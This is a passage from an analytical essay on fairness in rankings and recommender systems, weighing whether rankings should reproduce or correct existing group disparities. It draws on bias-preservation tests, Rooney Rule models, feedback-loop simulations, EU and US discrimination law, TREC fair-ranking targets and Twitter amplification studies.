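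The conclusion doesn't follow, though, because a platform cannot avoid influencing attention. As Lazar points out, a state can choose whether to interfere with speech, but a platform has to put posts in some order, and every order favours someone. The closest thing to a hands-off rule is showing the newest posts first. Lazar grants that this avoids judging which posts are better, but objects that it leaves users to do all the filtering.

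It doesn't determine the baseline either. Suppose everyone in the running network posts equally often. If the feed shows everyone's posts, 20% of the posts people see come from the minority. If it shows only posts from a user's own contacts, and people read all of them, the minority's share is 10.5%, the same as its share of the links. If each person instead reads the same number of posts from their contacts, the share is about 15%, because half of an average minority member's contacts belong to the minority, compared with about 6% of a majority member's.

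The second feed gives the average majority member's choices about twice the weight of the average minority member's, because majority members have about twice as many links. This weakens a possible defense of the feed, that it at least follows members' own choices. Lazar also observes that a platform partly shapes what its users come to prefer, so the choices are not entirely the members' own.

A better defence comes from the debate about search neutrality. In June 2006, Google changed its search algorithm, and Foundem, a British price-comparison website, fell from the top three results to around seventieth place. It still ranked highly on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine. Foundem's founders began a campaign for search neutrality, the idea that the law should require search engines to treat websites impartially.

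In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*, the law professor James Grimmelmann (2011) examines eight possible meanings of "neutral" and finds that none works. Treating all sites equally, for instance, defeats the purpose of a search engine, which people use because it tells sites apart. Grimmelmann also asks, in a passage that Goldman (2011) quotes in *Grimmelmann on "Search Neutrality"*, why Yahoo's opinion of Foundem should count as right and Google's as wrong. In *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism*, Goldman goes further and argues that the skew in search results benefits users because it comes from search engines trying to serve them.

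These writers oppose legal rules for search engines but do not claim that results should mirror society. However, in *Speech Engines*, Grimmelmann describes a search engine as an adviser who helps users reach their own goals. This suggests that a search engine's authority could rest on its users' trust rather than a mandate from society. An adviser would betray that trust by putting a social aim ahead of the client's goals. This is a good argument against corrections that make results worse for users.

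An adviser would recommend whichever accounts suit a particular user, which might give the minority more or less than either baseline, so the adviser model does not support reproducing a baseline. The model also gives no standing to the people being ranked, who often have the most at stake. When an employer searches for job candidates, for example, the adviser's client is the employer, not the candidates.

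### One world, two distributions

Phillips-Brown gives an example that shows why "reproduce the world" does not determine a baseline. A newspaper can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans, and decides to choose at random. It can be neutral between candidates or between parties, but not both. If it draws from all six, each candidate has the same chance, but the interview is twice as likely to go to a Republican as to a Democrat. If it draws a party first, the parties have equal chances, but each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican one in eight.

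A network that fills its ten places by lottery has the same choice:

| Neutral between | Minority's expected share of places | Chance for a minority member | Chance for a majority member |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Links | 10.5% | about 1 in 190 | about 1 in 90 |
| Groups | 50% | 1 in 40 | 1 in 160 |

The first two rows both describe the network as it is, while equal shares for groups are a stipulation. A count of members and a count of links taken on the same day would both be accurate, so two designers could each claim to be only reflecting the world and accuse the other of distorting it.

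A designer can choose between the two baselines by adding a reason. Links may seem the better baseline because they show whom members find interesting, or people may seem better because every member has an equal claim on the network. But either reason is a judgement about who ought to get attention, which the arguments from the lack of an agreed ideal and from authority were meant to let the designer avoid.

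## The case for correcting the baseline

*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) challenges the assumption, made in arguments for reproducing a baseline, that an existing distribution is a reasonable place to start. It tests fairness metrics against a program that perfectly predicts the recorded data, such as whom a company hired in the past. A metric is bias-preserving if this program always satisfies it, and bias-transforming if the program can fail it.

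Equal error rates for women and men are a bias-preserving criterion, because a program that copies past decisions makes no errors for either group. Equal hiring rates are a bias-transforming criterion, because a program that copies past decisions will not meet it if those decisions favoured men. Of the 20 metrics in a 2018 review, 11 are bias-preserving and seven are bias-transforming. The other two are bias-preserving only if the program can predict perfectly without using race or sex.

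### Applying the test to rankings

In the running example, the recorded data are people's links. A program that has this data can divide exposure in proportion to links or sort people by links, and the test gives different results for the two methods.

| Criterion | Exposure shared in proportion to links | People sorted by links |
|---|---|---|
| Minority's exposure share, target 10.5% | Passes | Fails |
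| Minority's exposure share, target 20% | Fails | Fails |
| Exposure in proportion to merit, measured by links | Passes | Fails |
| Expected exposure, with links as relevance | Fails | Passes |

The first two criteria use the same formula with different targets, and only the first is bias-preserving. The top-k share, Skew@k and the floors in FA\*IR can also take either target, so whether a ranking metric is bias-preserving often depends on its target share. For yes-or-no decisions, a perfect classifier satisfies all the bias-preserving metrics. No single ranking can do this, because some criteria reward sorting by relevance while others reward sharing exposure.

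Whether a fairness rule is bias-preserving or bias-transforming also depends on which record the program predicts. LinkedIn's re-ranker follows a rule that reproduces the gender mix of the pool of matching candidates. A program that perfectly predicted whom recruiters contacted in the past could break that rule, so the rule is bias-transforming with respect to past contacts.

### The status quo is not neutral

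1. Existing distributions partly record causes that have nothing to do with merit, such as past exclusion and the size of a person's group.
2. A ranking that reproduces such a distribution passes on the effects of those causes.
3. Passing them on is a choice, and it needs as much justification as correcting them.
4. So nobody can defend reproduction just by calling it neutral, and a ranking should correct the baseline where its causes are unjust.

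Wachter and colleagues illustrate this with England's school grades in 2020. Students couldn't sit exams because of the pandemic, so the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to predict their grades and adjust them to match past results at each student's school. A strong student could get a lower grade than she deserved because earlier students at her school had done badly. Poorer students and those from ethnic minorities lost out more often. The algorithm worked as its designers intended. After a public outcry, students got the grades their teachers had predicted, but this didn't address why some schools had weaker results.

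A ranking by links has a similar effect in the running network, where minority members have fewer links mainly because their group is smaller.

Homophily in a network could have been shaped by past discrimination. That possibility weakens the objection that it is unclear what injustice a ranking would correct in the running network, where nobody excluded anyone and people only preferred their own group. Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, gives a reason to be suspicious of such explanations. Drawing on the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, she describes "naturalization", which means presenting a racial inequality as a natural occurrence. For example, someone might explain segregated neighbourhoods in the United States by people's wish to live among others like themselves, and leave out the discriminatory housing policies that shaped those neighbourhoods.

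That is a good reason to look into a network's history, but it doesn't show what the history was. The same 10.5% could arise in a network of photographers who mostly follow users of their own brand of camera, and few people would call that unjust. Premise 4 therefore needs evidence about the particular network. Wachter and colleagues accept a similar limit when they write that anyone who sees no problem in existing inequality can reject their objection to preserving it.

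A second difficulty is deciding how much of a distribution needs correcting. *Privilege Scores* (Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the real world with a fictional fair one in which a trait such as gender has no effect on the outcome. In an invented example, a bank's program gives a woman a 30% chance of repaying a mortgage. With data from the fair world it would give her 97%, so her privilege score is −0.67. In the running example network, both groups would average about 15 links if group had no effect on them. Minority members actually average about 7 fewer than that, and majority members about 2 more.

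The method also splits the score by cause, so people can argue about each part. The bank might say that part of Amina's gap comes from her choice of career, which it considers a legitimate reason to refuse a loan. But someone has to supply a causal diagram, and a wrong diagram gives a wrong score. The argument from the status quo puts the burden of proof on both sides, but it doesn't show that the right target is the minority's share of the population.

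### Understated scores

1. The scores of one group understate its members' merit.
2. Sorting by these scores therefore puts some weaker candidates above stronger ones.
3. A minimum share for the group moves up its highest-scoring members, who are the most likely to have been ranked too low.
4. So a correction can make the ranking more accurate, even for readers who care only about merit.

On this view, merit should decide the order, but the scores used to measure it are biased. Suppose four men have true scores of 90, 80, 60 and 40, and four women have 85, 70, 50 and 30. An employer who undervalues women by half sees their scores as 42.5, 35, 25 and 15, and fills four places with three men and one woman, whose true scores total 315. If at least half of the places at every depth, rounded down, must go to women, the employer's top four have true scores of 90, 85, 80 and 70, which is the correct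 order and totals 325.

The rule works because the bias leaves the order among the women unchanged. The employer knows who the best woman is but not where she belongs among the men.

In *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out when reserving one finalist place for a minority candidate leads to better finalists. They study the Rooney Rule, which the US National Football League adopted in 2002. The rule originally required teams to interview at least one minority candidate for head coach. The model has α minority applicants for every majority applicant, and both groups' true potential follows the same distribution. The chance that someone's potential exceeds t is t^−(1+δ), so when δ is small, the best applicants are far better than the rest. A committee judges majority applicants correctly but divides the potential of minority applicants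 by β, then picks the finalists who seem best.

The simplest case is a committee so biased that it ranks every majority applicant above every minority applicant, with two finalists. Reserving one place swaps the second-best majority applicant for the best minority applicant. This raises the expected total potential if

α^(1/(1+δ)) > δ/(1+δ)

The left side is the expected potential of the best minority applicant, as a fraction of that of the best majority applicant. The right side is the same fraction for the second-best majority applicant. If the 1,000 people in the running example were applicants, α would be 200/800, or 0.25:

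| δ | Second-best majority applicant | Best minority applicant | Effect of the rule on the two finalists' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | Rises by about 5% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.63 | Falls by about 2% |

Even against an extremely biased committee, then, the rule can lower quality if the minority is small and applicants are fairly even in talent. The case for the rule is weaker still when bias is milder. With groups of equal size, two finalists and δ = 1, their formula gives a threshold of β ≈ 1.85, so the rule raises expected quality only if the committee values minority applicants at about 54% of their true potential or less. When bias is milder than that, a committee that picks no minority finalist usually has good reason for its choice.

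That threshold is high but not absurd. *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) cites research in which women in managerial jobs had to show roughly twice as much evidence of competence as men to seem equally competent.

The rule is more likely to improve a longer shortlist. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if the rule raises expected quality with some number of finalists, it also does so with one more. With the extremely biased committee and a 20% minority, reserving one place produces a better shortlist 36% of the time when there are two finalists and 89% of the time when there are ten. The 89% is also the chance that the true top ten would include someone from the minority.

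Celis and colleagues extend the model to whole rankings by requiring a minimum share for the undervalued group at every depth. They prove that if both groups' true scores come from the same distribution, whatever its shape, the undervalued group's expected share of the true top k equals its share of the candidates, which makes that share an obvious choice for the minimum. They also prove that when scores are spread evenly over a range, this minimum recovers nearly all the quality lost to bias on a long list, and the ranking's maker can set it without knowing how large the bias is.

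They tested the floors on the results of 384,977 students who took the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology in 2009. In one set of simulations, they treated the exam scores as true and had a biased recruiter divide the women's scores by two or four before ranking 1,000 candidates. Floors up to the women's share of the candidates raised the true quality of the top 100. When the recruiter was unbiased, a floor lowered that quality only slightly unless it was very strict.

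In another test, they assumed that the exam understated women's ability, and raised the women's scores until their average matched the men's. A floor on women's share then improved the average quality of 10,000 admitted students if it was between 11% and 19.4%. Women were about 25% of the candidates, so a floor at their full share would have been too high. This is probably because the men's scores were more spread out, which puts more men among the very highest scores even when the averages are equal.

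### Checking for bias

The argument from understated scores depends on premise 1. If the women's low scores in the eight-applicant example were accurate, the rule would reduce the total from 272.5 to 247.5, a 9% loss. People who assume that "we're all equal" read a score gap as bias, and people who assume that "what you see is what you get" read it as merit.

Hiring records alone don't settle the question. Kleinberg and Raghavan show how to estimate a committee's bias from its past choices. Suppose a department makes one appointment a year, a fifth of its applicants each year are from a minority, and it has appointed one minority applicant in 20 years. With δ = 1, their formula gives a bias of about 2.2, meaning the department values minority applicants at less than half their worth. But the formula assumes that the two groups are equally good, so it counts any shortfall that chance doesn't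 explain as bias.

Comparing the quality of the people hired can also mislead. Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine two departments that each see one minority and one majority applicant a year, whose quality is equally likely to be 1, 5, 9 or 13. Department A hires the minority applicant only if she is more than twice as good as the majority applicant, and Department B only if she is more than three times as good. The minority applicants hired by B have an average quality of 9, compared with 10 at A, even though B requires a larger advantage. This is because a minority applicant of quality 13 competing with a majority applicant of quality 5 is hired at A but not at B.

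Randomized tests isolate the effect of a name, so they are better evidence. They can also show that a correction would go in the wrong direction. The chatbots that Gillani and Baig tested recommended doctors with women's names slightly more often than otherwise identical doctors with men's names, so a floor justified by bias against women would not have made those recommendations more accurate.

### Feedback

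1. People follow, play and hire those whom a ranking shows them.
2. The next ranking learns from these choices.
3. So a ranking that reproduces a gap today helps to create tomorrow's gap, which may be larger.
4. So even someone who only wants to keep the present distribution may have to correct the ranking.

The evidence comes mostly from simulations. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) models a service like "People you may know" on a network of 1,000 members, 35% of them in a minority. Majority members started with about 30% more connections than minority members. The service suggested lists of 20 people, and members were more likely to connect if they already had a large network, shared contacts with the other person or resembled them. After 2,500 steps, the gap had grown to about 60%, although the service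 did not use group membership.

Feedback doesn't always favour the majority. *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (Fabbri, Croci and colleagues, 2021) adapted a network of 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, to make versions with different group sizes and degrees of homophily. It ran 20 rounds with four recommenders. In each round a fifth of the users got three suggestions, and on average each accepted one. Minorities that mostly followed their own members got more than their population share of the suggestions, and their share kept growing. A minority that mostly followed the majority got less than its population share, and the gap widened slightly over time.

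These results fit a pattern in which recommenders widen whichever gap already exists. If people in both groups follow about the same number of others, the homophilic minorities in these networks would have started with more than their population share of incoming links, and the other minority with less. The minority in the running network starts behind, so feedback would probably put it further behind.

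The extra attention also went to very few people, so a group can gain while most of its members do not. In the network with a homophilic minority of 10%, the best-connected 1% of that minority got more than three quarters of the group's exposure after only five rounds.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares five recommenders over repeated rounds, measuring each group's visibility in the top 10% by PageRank. Four reduced the minority's visibility more often than they reduced the majority's. The fifth, which suggests people in similar network positions whether or not they are popular, weakened the advantage of those who already had many links.

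Ordering posts at random may not help either. *Authenticity and exclusion* (2024) simulates 1,000 users over 10,000 steps and finds that a small minority's professional posts got less visibility in homophilic networks. The disadvantage remained when the feed picked posts at random, because the network still determined who saw them.

An average across countries can hide harm to listeners in some of them. In *Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops*, Lesota, Geiger and Walder (2024) simulated repeated music recommendations for listeners in different countries. Most recommenders reduced the share of music by local artists, most of all for listeners in less represented countries such as Finland. Some kept the average shares of local and American music steady but still got the mix wrong for particular countries.

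### Whether a correction lasts

Akpinar and colleagues repeated their simulation with a rule that gave both groups the same average exposure. The rule reduced the majority's share of exposure from 75.5% to 66.3%, close to its 65% share of the members. An auditor looking only at the lists would have been satisfied, but the gap in connections still grew, though more slowly. On average, minority members started with about 26 connections and ended with only about two more than they would have had without the rule.

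This happened because majority members had larger networks, so they used the service more often, and because they were more likely to connect with the people it suggested. A second rule, which equalized the two groups' chances of gaining a connection when suggested, added 2.6 connections. It had the same weakness, since it covered the people on the lists but did not address who was reading them.

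Akpinar and colleagues also derive a long-run formula for a simpler model, similar to the growth model of Karimi and colleagues. With a 20% minority and a fourfold preference for one's own group, that growth model gave the minority about 16% of the link ends. If the minority gets 20% of the suggestions, it ends up with about 17% of the link ends. By the same reasoning, it would need about 29% of the suggestions to reach 20%. Setting a group's share of suggestions equal to its population share can therefore be too little to give it that share of the link ends.

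Corrections have worked better in simulations of music recommendation. In *Break the Loop* (2021), Ferraro, Serra and Bauer moved male artists down each list by a set number of places. Simulated listeners played more songs by women, and the recommender, which learned from those plays, gradually suggested more women itself. In a follow-up, *It's Not You, It's Me* (2024), Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer found that the method of re-ranking affected fairness over time more than the way listeners chose songs. Corrections may have worked better in music because listeners care less about an artist's gender than Akpinar and colleagues' members cared about similarity.

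A correction can also reduce bias in the people who use it. Celis, Hays and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias*, modelled a panel that repeatedly picks a shortlist and then sees how good its choices were. A biased panel picks few minority candidates, so it rarely sees evidence that it underrates them, and its bias fades at a rate of roughly one over the number of applicants. If one place is reserved for a minority candidate, the rate is roughly one over the length of the shortlist, which is much faster when there are 1,000 applicants for ten places.

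An online experiment tested this with coloured tiles in place of people. Participants saw values below the true ones for tiles of one colour. They earned more for choosing valuable tiles and learned the true values after each round. Those who had to include some tiles of the undervalued colour went on to choose significantly more of them than the rule required, with little loss in total value. This is weak evidence about hiring, because tiles carry no stereotypes and real employers rarely get such quick and exact feedback.

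The evidence on feedback is still thin. For their review, *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested their methods over repeated rounds or in live trials. Only six reported both fairness and performance. Simulations also depend on their assumptions. Fabbri and colleagues leave out links that people make without a recommendation, and Akpinar and colleagues assume that well-connected members use the service more. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) concludes that no fairness intervention is beneficial everywhere, because the outcome depends on how a particular system responds. It is therefore sensible to keep measuring the links people make after a correction, as well as the recommendation lists.

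Feedback is a strong reason to stop a ranking from widening a gap, and people who favour reproducing the baseline should accept it. But it is not a reason to shrink the gap that was there at the start.

### Equality

1. Some groups are at an unjust disadvantage.
2. Institutions that distribute valuable things should reduce unjust disadvantage when they can do so at a reasonable cost.
3. Rankings distribute attention, which leads to jobs, income and influence.
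4. So a ranking should give disadvantaged groups more than their share of the unequal baseline.

This is the only one of the four arguments that would justify a correction even if the scores were accurate and the gap stable. Wachter and colleagues connect it to the legal distinction between formal equality, which means treating everyone by the same rule, and substantive equality, which means changing the conditions that leave some people worse off under that rule. Supporters of this argument do not claim that a correction makes the ranking more accurate, so they have to justify the correction's drawbacks.

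Some of the harm from correcting the baseline falls on the people who are moved down. Raising the minority's exposure on the running list from 14.2% to 20% would reduce the exposure of the eight majority members by about 7% on average. That seems tolerable, especially if a lottery spreads the loss over many lists. Losing the tenth place, or the last interview for a job, is much worse, and the person who loses it may never have gained anything from belonging to the majority. A defender of correction can reply that nobody is entitled to a place they owe partly to the size of their group. This is a fair justification for the majority's loss as a group, but it offers little to the person who loses the place.

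A group-based rule can also help the wrong people, because a minimum share for the minority moves up its highest-ranked members first, and they are often the least disadvantaged. Individual scores like those of Bothmann and colleagues would target the help better, but they require collecting more sensitive data and agreeing on what causes what.

Correcting a ranking may also stigmatize the group it favors. If employers know that a ranking reserves places for a group, they may take everyone in that group less seriously, including those who would have ranked highly anyway. Kleinberg and Raghavan report the worry that a rule that brings in weaker candidates will reinforce the stereotypes it was meant to weaken. The tile experiment suggests the opposite, but its undervalued tiles really were better than they looked. The risk is therefore greatest when the scores are accurate, and in that case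 equality is the only justification left for a correction.

Correcting a ranking can make it less useful, although the loss is often small. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025) models an employer who undervalues one group and must select equally from both groups. When the employer's estimates put the undervalued group at 70% of its true value, the equal-selection rule lowered the total estimated value of the people selected by less than 6%. Because those estimates are biased, the true loss would be smaller, and there might even be a gain. The loss would be larger if one group really had far fewer qualified candidates.

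A correction can harm the people it is meant to help. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a bank that approves loans for every group at the same rate. If past injustice has left one group with lower wages, some of its members will get loans they can't repay, and bankruptcies will make the inequality worse. The risk is smaller when a ranking corrects how attention is shared, because attention doesn't have to be repaid.

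The most basic objection is that moving people up or down a ranking because of their group is itself discrimination. Watson-Daniels answers that applying one rule to everyone looks fair only if we ignore who was excluded before, and that talk of "preferential" treatment diverts attention from the original inequality. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks identical treatment is automatically fair, but it doesn't answer someone who accepts the history and still thinks that no individual should lose a place because of race or sex.

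Some corrections avoid this dispute because they don't use group labels. A network could recommend people in similar positions instead of popular ones, or stop counting links from long ago. These changes may shrink the gap less than a floor would, and their effect on a group is uncertain until someone measures it.

### The legal position

EU law prohibits direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as sex or ethnicity, and indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a minimum height of 180 cm, which excludes most women. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim that a less harmful rule would not achieve. Wachter and colleagues infer that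 an employer whose system reproduces an old disparity may have to justify it in court. EU law also allows positive action, within limits. In *Marschall* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice accepted a preference for women over equally qualified men, provided that a man could still win on individual grounds. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that preferred less qualified women. Directive 2022/2381 gave large listed companies until June 30, 2026 to reach a target of 40% of non-executive directors, or 33% of all directors, from the under-represented sex, with preference for that sex among equally qualified candidates. In hiring, breaking near-ties in a group's favour is therefore much safer than a floor that can put a weaker candidate above a stronger one.

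US law leaves employers less room. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers and employment agencies from treating people differently because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A 1991 amendment also bars them from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on those grounds. If a court counted a re-ranker's scores as a test, a floor for one group would come close to what the amendment describes. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) it held that members of a majority need no extra evidence to bring a discrimination claim. Title VII also prohibits neutral practices that disproportionately harm a group and are not necessary for the job. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give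 such cases low priority, but workers can still bring them. An American employer can therefore be sued for reproducing a disparity or for correcting it by group. These employment rules do not directly govern a social network that suggests accounts to follow.

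## Targets between reproducing and correcting

A designer who is not convinced by either reproducing or fully correcting an existing inequality can average the two targets, address only the inequality that the ranking adds, or choose a target based on the list's purpose.

### Halfway targets for Wikipedia

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) runs contests between search systems. In its 2021 and 2022 contests on fair ranking, each team received search terms for a topic and returned ranked lists of relevant Wikipedia articles for volunteer editors to improve. Editors have limited time, so the order of a list affects which articles they improve.

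Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track*, explain why they rejected both pure targets. A target equal to the current mix of relevant articles would reward systems for reproducing Wikipedia's own biases. Equal exposure for all groups would ignore real differences in relevance. For example, a list of articles on sumo wrestling ought to be mostly about Japan. The organizers also had no good data on what the mix would be if neither Wikipedia nor society were biased. They therefore used an average:

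target share of a group = ½ × (its share of the relevant articles + its reference share)

The reference share for a place is its share of the world's population. For gender, the reference shares are 49.5% women, 49.5% men and 1% everyone else. About 19% of the biographies in the 2021 data were about women, so a topic with that mix would have a target of about 34% women. Coverage of places was similarly uneven, with more than twice as many articles about Europe as about Asia, which has nearly six times Europe's population.

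Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023) kept the formula in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* and added attributes such as occupation, popularity and the first letter of the title, which matters because editors often work through articles alphabetically. Only places and gender had averaged targets, while the target for each other attribute was its distribution among the relevant articles. The contest therefore corrected half of the gender gap but reproduced the whole imbalance between occupations.

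The average requires the biggest changes where the relevant articles are most one-sided. For one 2022 topic, more than half of the relevant articles were about athletes, and women were only about 2% of the people with a recorded gender. The organizers' figures imply a target of about 26%. For another topic, women were 33% and the target was 41%. Even 26% was probably achievable, because an average topic had about 55,000 relevant articles and a list had only 500 places.

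### Articles without a known group

About 70% of the articles in the 2021 data had no recorded gender, mostly because they were not about a person. Population figures don't show how much attention an article about a bridge should get, so the organizers left the share of articles with no recorded gender unchanged and averaged the existing and population shares only for the rest.

Suppose a topic has 1,000 relevant articles, of which 80 are about women, 320 are about men and 600 have no recorded gender. The 600 articles keep 60% of the exposure. Women make up 20% of the other 400 articles, and their target is halfway between that and the 49.5% in the gender split. This gives them about 35% of the remaining exposure, or 14% of the total. If the organizers had averaged the whole list with the gender split, the 600 articles would have dropped to 30% of the exposure for no good reason.

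When an article had a known place but no known gender, or the reverse, the organizers averaged only the attribute they knew. In the 2021 single-list task, they ignored articles with neither attribute known. The 2022 code counted those articles as a separate category, because attributes such as the first letter are always known.

### How the contestants did

In the single-list task, a list's score was its relevance score multiplied by its fairness score, both between 0 and 1. The fairness score measured how close the groups' shares of exposure were to the target. A second task required 100 lists per topic and was scored by expected exposure loss, for which lower is better.

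| Contest | Best single-list score | Its relevance | Its fairness | Lowest loss over 100 lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.176 | 0.207 | 0.830 | 14.90 |
| 2022 | 0.363 | 0.724 | 0.499 | 1.12 |

The two years' results are not comparable, because the organizers changed the attributes, the length of the lists and the way they judged relevance. Comparisons within a year are more informative. In 2021, one of the winning team's entries, which seems to have ranked by relevance alone, had a fairness score of 0.656. The winning entry came much closer to the target, and its relevance score was only about 2% lower.

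In 2022, an entry that apparently ignored fairness had the highest fairness score in the single-list task, at 0.525. The winning entry scored slightly lower on fairness but much higher on relevance. The attributes formed more than 11 million combinations, and probably no list of 500 articles could come close to a target spread over so many.

A high score shows that a system can reach the target, which doesn't make the target a good one.

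### Why one half?

In the running example, the halfway point between the minority's 10.5% share of the links and its 20% share of the people is about 15%. The list gives the minority 14.2% of the exposure, so it falls only about one point short. The general formula is

target = w × population share + (1 − w) × link share

and the list would meet it exactly at w ≈ 0.39. The organizers call their average a compromise but don't argue for a weight of one half in particular. Three arguments are available, and none of them is strong.

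The weight could express uncertainty about which target is right. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that the minority deserves 20% of the attention and that it deserves 10.5%. If the harm from a wrong target grows with the square of the error, the halfway point minimises the expected harm. If the harm is proportional to the error, every target between the two is equally good, but once one view seems more likely, that view's target is best.

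The weight w could instead be the fraction of the gap that has unjust causes. This would justify a particular value, but someone would have to measure the fraction for each network. In the example network, group size and homophily explain the whole gap, so someone who thinks neither should affect attention would set w to 1.

The average could also be a bargain between people who disagree. Averaging their positions seems fair if both sides have equal standing, but the result depends on what each side asks for. If one side asked for equal shares for the two groups instead of population shares, the average would rise from 15% to 30%. The TREC formula has the same weakness, since it uses population shares for places and equal shares for gender.

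A halfway target also moves toward full correction if the designer keeps updating the baseline. Suppose the minority's share of the links rises each year to match its share of the exposure, and the designer then recalculates the target. The gap would shrink from 9.5 points to 4.75, then 2.4, then 1.2 after three years. In practice, links follow exposure less closely, as the simulations of connection recommenders showed. To keep the target halfway, the designer would have to fix the baseline at one date.

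### No amplification

Another compromise is to require that the gap between groups in a ranking be no larger than the gap in a chosen baseline. This rule forbids only adding to the inequality, so the designer may still reduce it, which a rule to reproduce the baseline would not allow. LinkedIn's re-ranker came close to this rule by keeping the gender mix of its results near that of the matching candidates.

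People who disagree about existing inequality can still accept the rule, which is its main appeal. The main difficulty is deciding what the world would look like without the ranking.

When Twitter began ranking its home timeline by predicted relevance in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared these users with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. For any set of posts, it counted the people in each group who saw at least one. An amplification of 0% means that people in both groups were equally likely to see at least one of the posts, and 100% means that people with the ranked feed were twice as likely.

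They applied this to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of every major party, but in six of the seven countries it helped the largest mainstream party of the right significantly more than its counterpart on the left. In Canada, it increased reach by 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in the United Kingdom by 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The difference in Germany was not significant. If the two Canadian parties had reached equally many people on the old feed, ranking would have given the Conservatives about 65% of their combined reach.

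Being in government does not explain the pattern, since Canada's Conservatives were in opposition. Parties on the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones.

When Huszár and colleagues compared individual politicians instead of parties, the link between party and amplification disappeared. Both results can hold because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose each party has two politicians, who both reach the same 10 people on the old feed. On the ranked feed, each politician reaches 20 people. If one party's politicians reach the same 20 people, the party's reach has doubled. If the other party's politicians reach separate groups of 20, its reach has quadrupled, although every politician gained equally. An auditor therefore has to decide whether the rule protects parties or politicians.

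The experiment has two weaknesses. People on the old feed still saw posts that others had found through the ranked feed and shared, so the true effect is probably larger than the measured one. Twitter had also used the differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the system under test kept changing.

An average over all readers can hide opposite effects on different readers. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* looked at posts from accounts that participants already followed. Twitter's algorithm raised the visibility of far-left accounts by about 22% for the 51 far-left participants.

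### Compared with what?

A newest-first feed is a baseline that people can understand and test, but it has its own biases. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) found that news outlets dominated Twitter's chronological feed much more than its ranked one, and that accounts can spam a chronological feed by posting often. The published version of the study also found that posts in the ranked feed were more partisan, angrier and more hostile to the other political side.

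Other researchers compare a system's output with its input. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compares how often items carry warnings, for example about blood or gore, in a system's recommendations and in each user's history. In one of its datasets, random recommendations amplified sensitive content the most. Random selection favors no item, but it ignores the preferences of users who had been avoiding such content.

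*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) compares what people consume with what they would consume without a recommender. Its simulated users would have reached niche content if they had blindly followed every recommendation. When they chose by their own preferences, they consumed less of the extreme content than they would have without the recommender. So a recommender can amplify a topic in its recommendations while reducing how much of it people consume.

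The choice of comparison decides the verdict on the running list. The feeds in this table assume that everyone in the network posts equally often:

| Comparison | Minority's share | The list, with 14.2% of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 10.5% | Adds no inequality |
| Newest posts by each reader's contacts, same number per reader | about 15% | Adds a little |
| Newest posts by everyone | 20% | Adds about six points |

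### What the rule permits

If exposure is compared with links, the rule prohibits sorting people by degree (their number of links), which would leave the minority out of the top ten. It permits a list that gives the minority 10.5% of the exposure, regardless of why the network has so few links to minority members. Under the same rule, an employer's ranking could pass on the full effect of past discrimination, as long as it did not add to that effect.

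The rule can also fail to count a system's own past effects. If a network's recommendations helped create today's links, this year's baseline includes the inequality that the system added last year. Small tolerances also add up. If an auditor lets the minority's share fall by 2% of its value each month, measured against the month before, a share of 10.5% drops to 8.2% after a year. A permanent control group like Twitter's helps, although its members still belong to a network that ranking has shaped.

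In image search, whether a ranking satisfies the rule depends on whether its results are compared with the available pictures or with the people those pictures are meant to show. For "CEO", women were 11% of the people in the results but 27% of actual chief executives. Kay and colleagues did not test whether the ranking caused this gap or whether the web already had too few pictures of women in that job. If the web had too few, the ranking may have added nothing to the gap, and the 11% would satisfy the rule when compared with the available pictures, but searchers would still see a misleading page.

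### Describing and allocating

The right target may depend on what the list is for. Accuracy matters most for lists that mainly describe the world, such as a "most followed" list. Other lists mainly allocate opportunities, such as a list of job candidates, and there the main question is who should get the opportunity.

The TREC lists are a clear case of allocation. An editor who sees many articles about women on a list of pages to improve is unlikely to conclude that most notable people are women. The argument from accuracy is therefore weak there, and a weight above one half would be easier to defend than in an encyclopedia entry that names a field's leading figures.

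Image search is a better test, because researchers have measured its effects on both beliefs and ambitions.

### What image results do to beliefs

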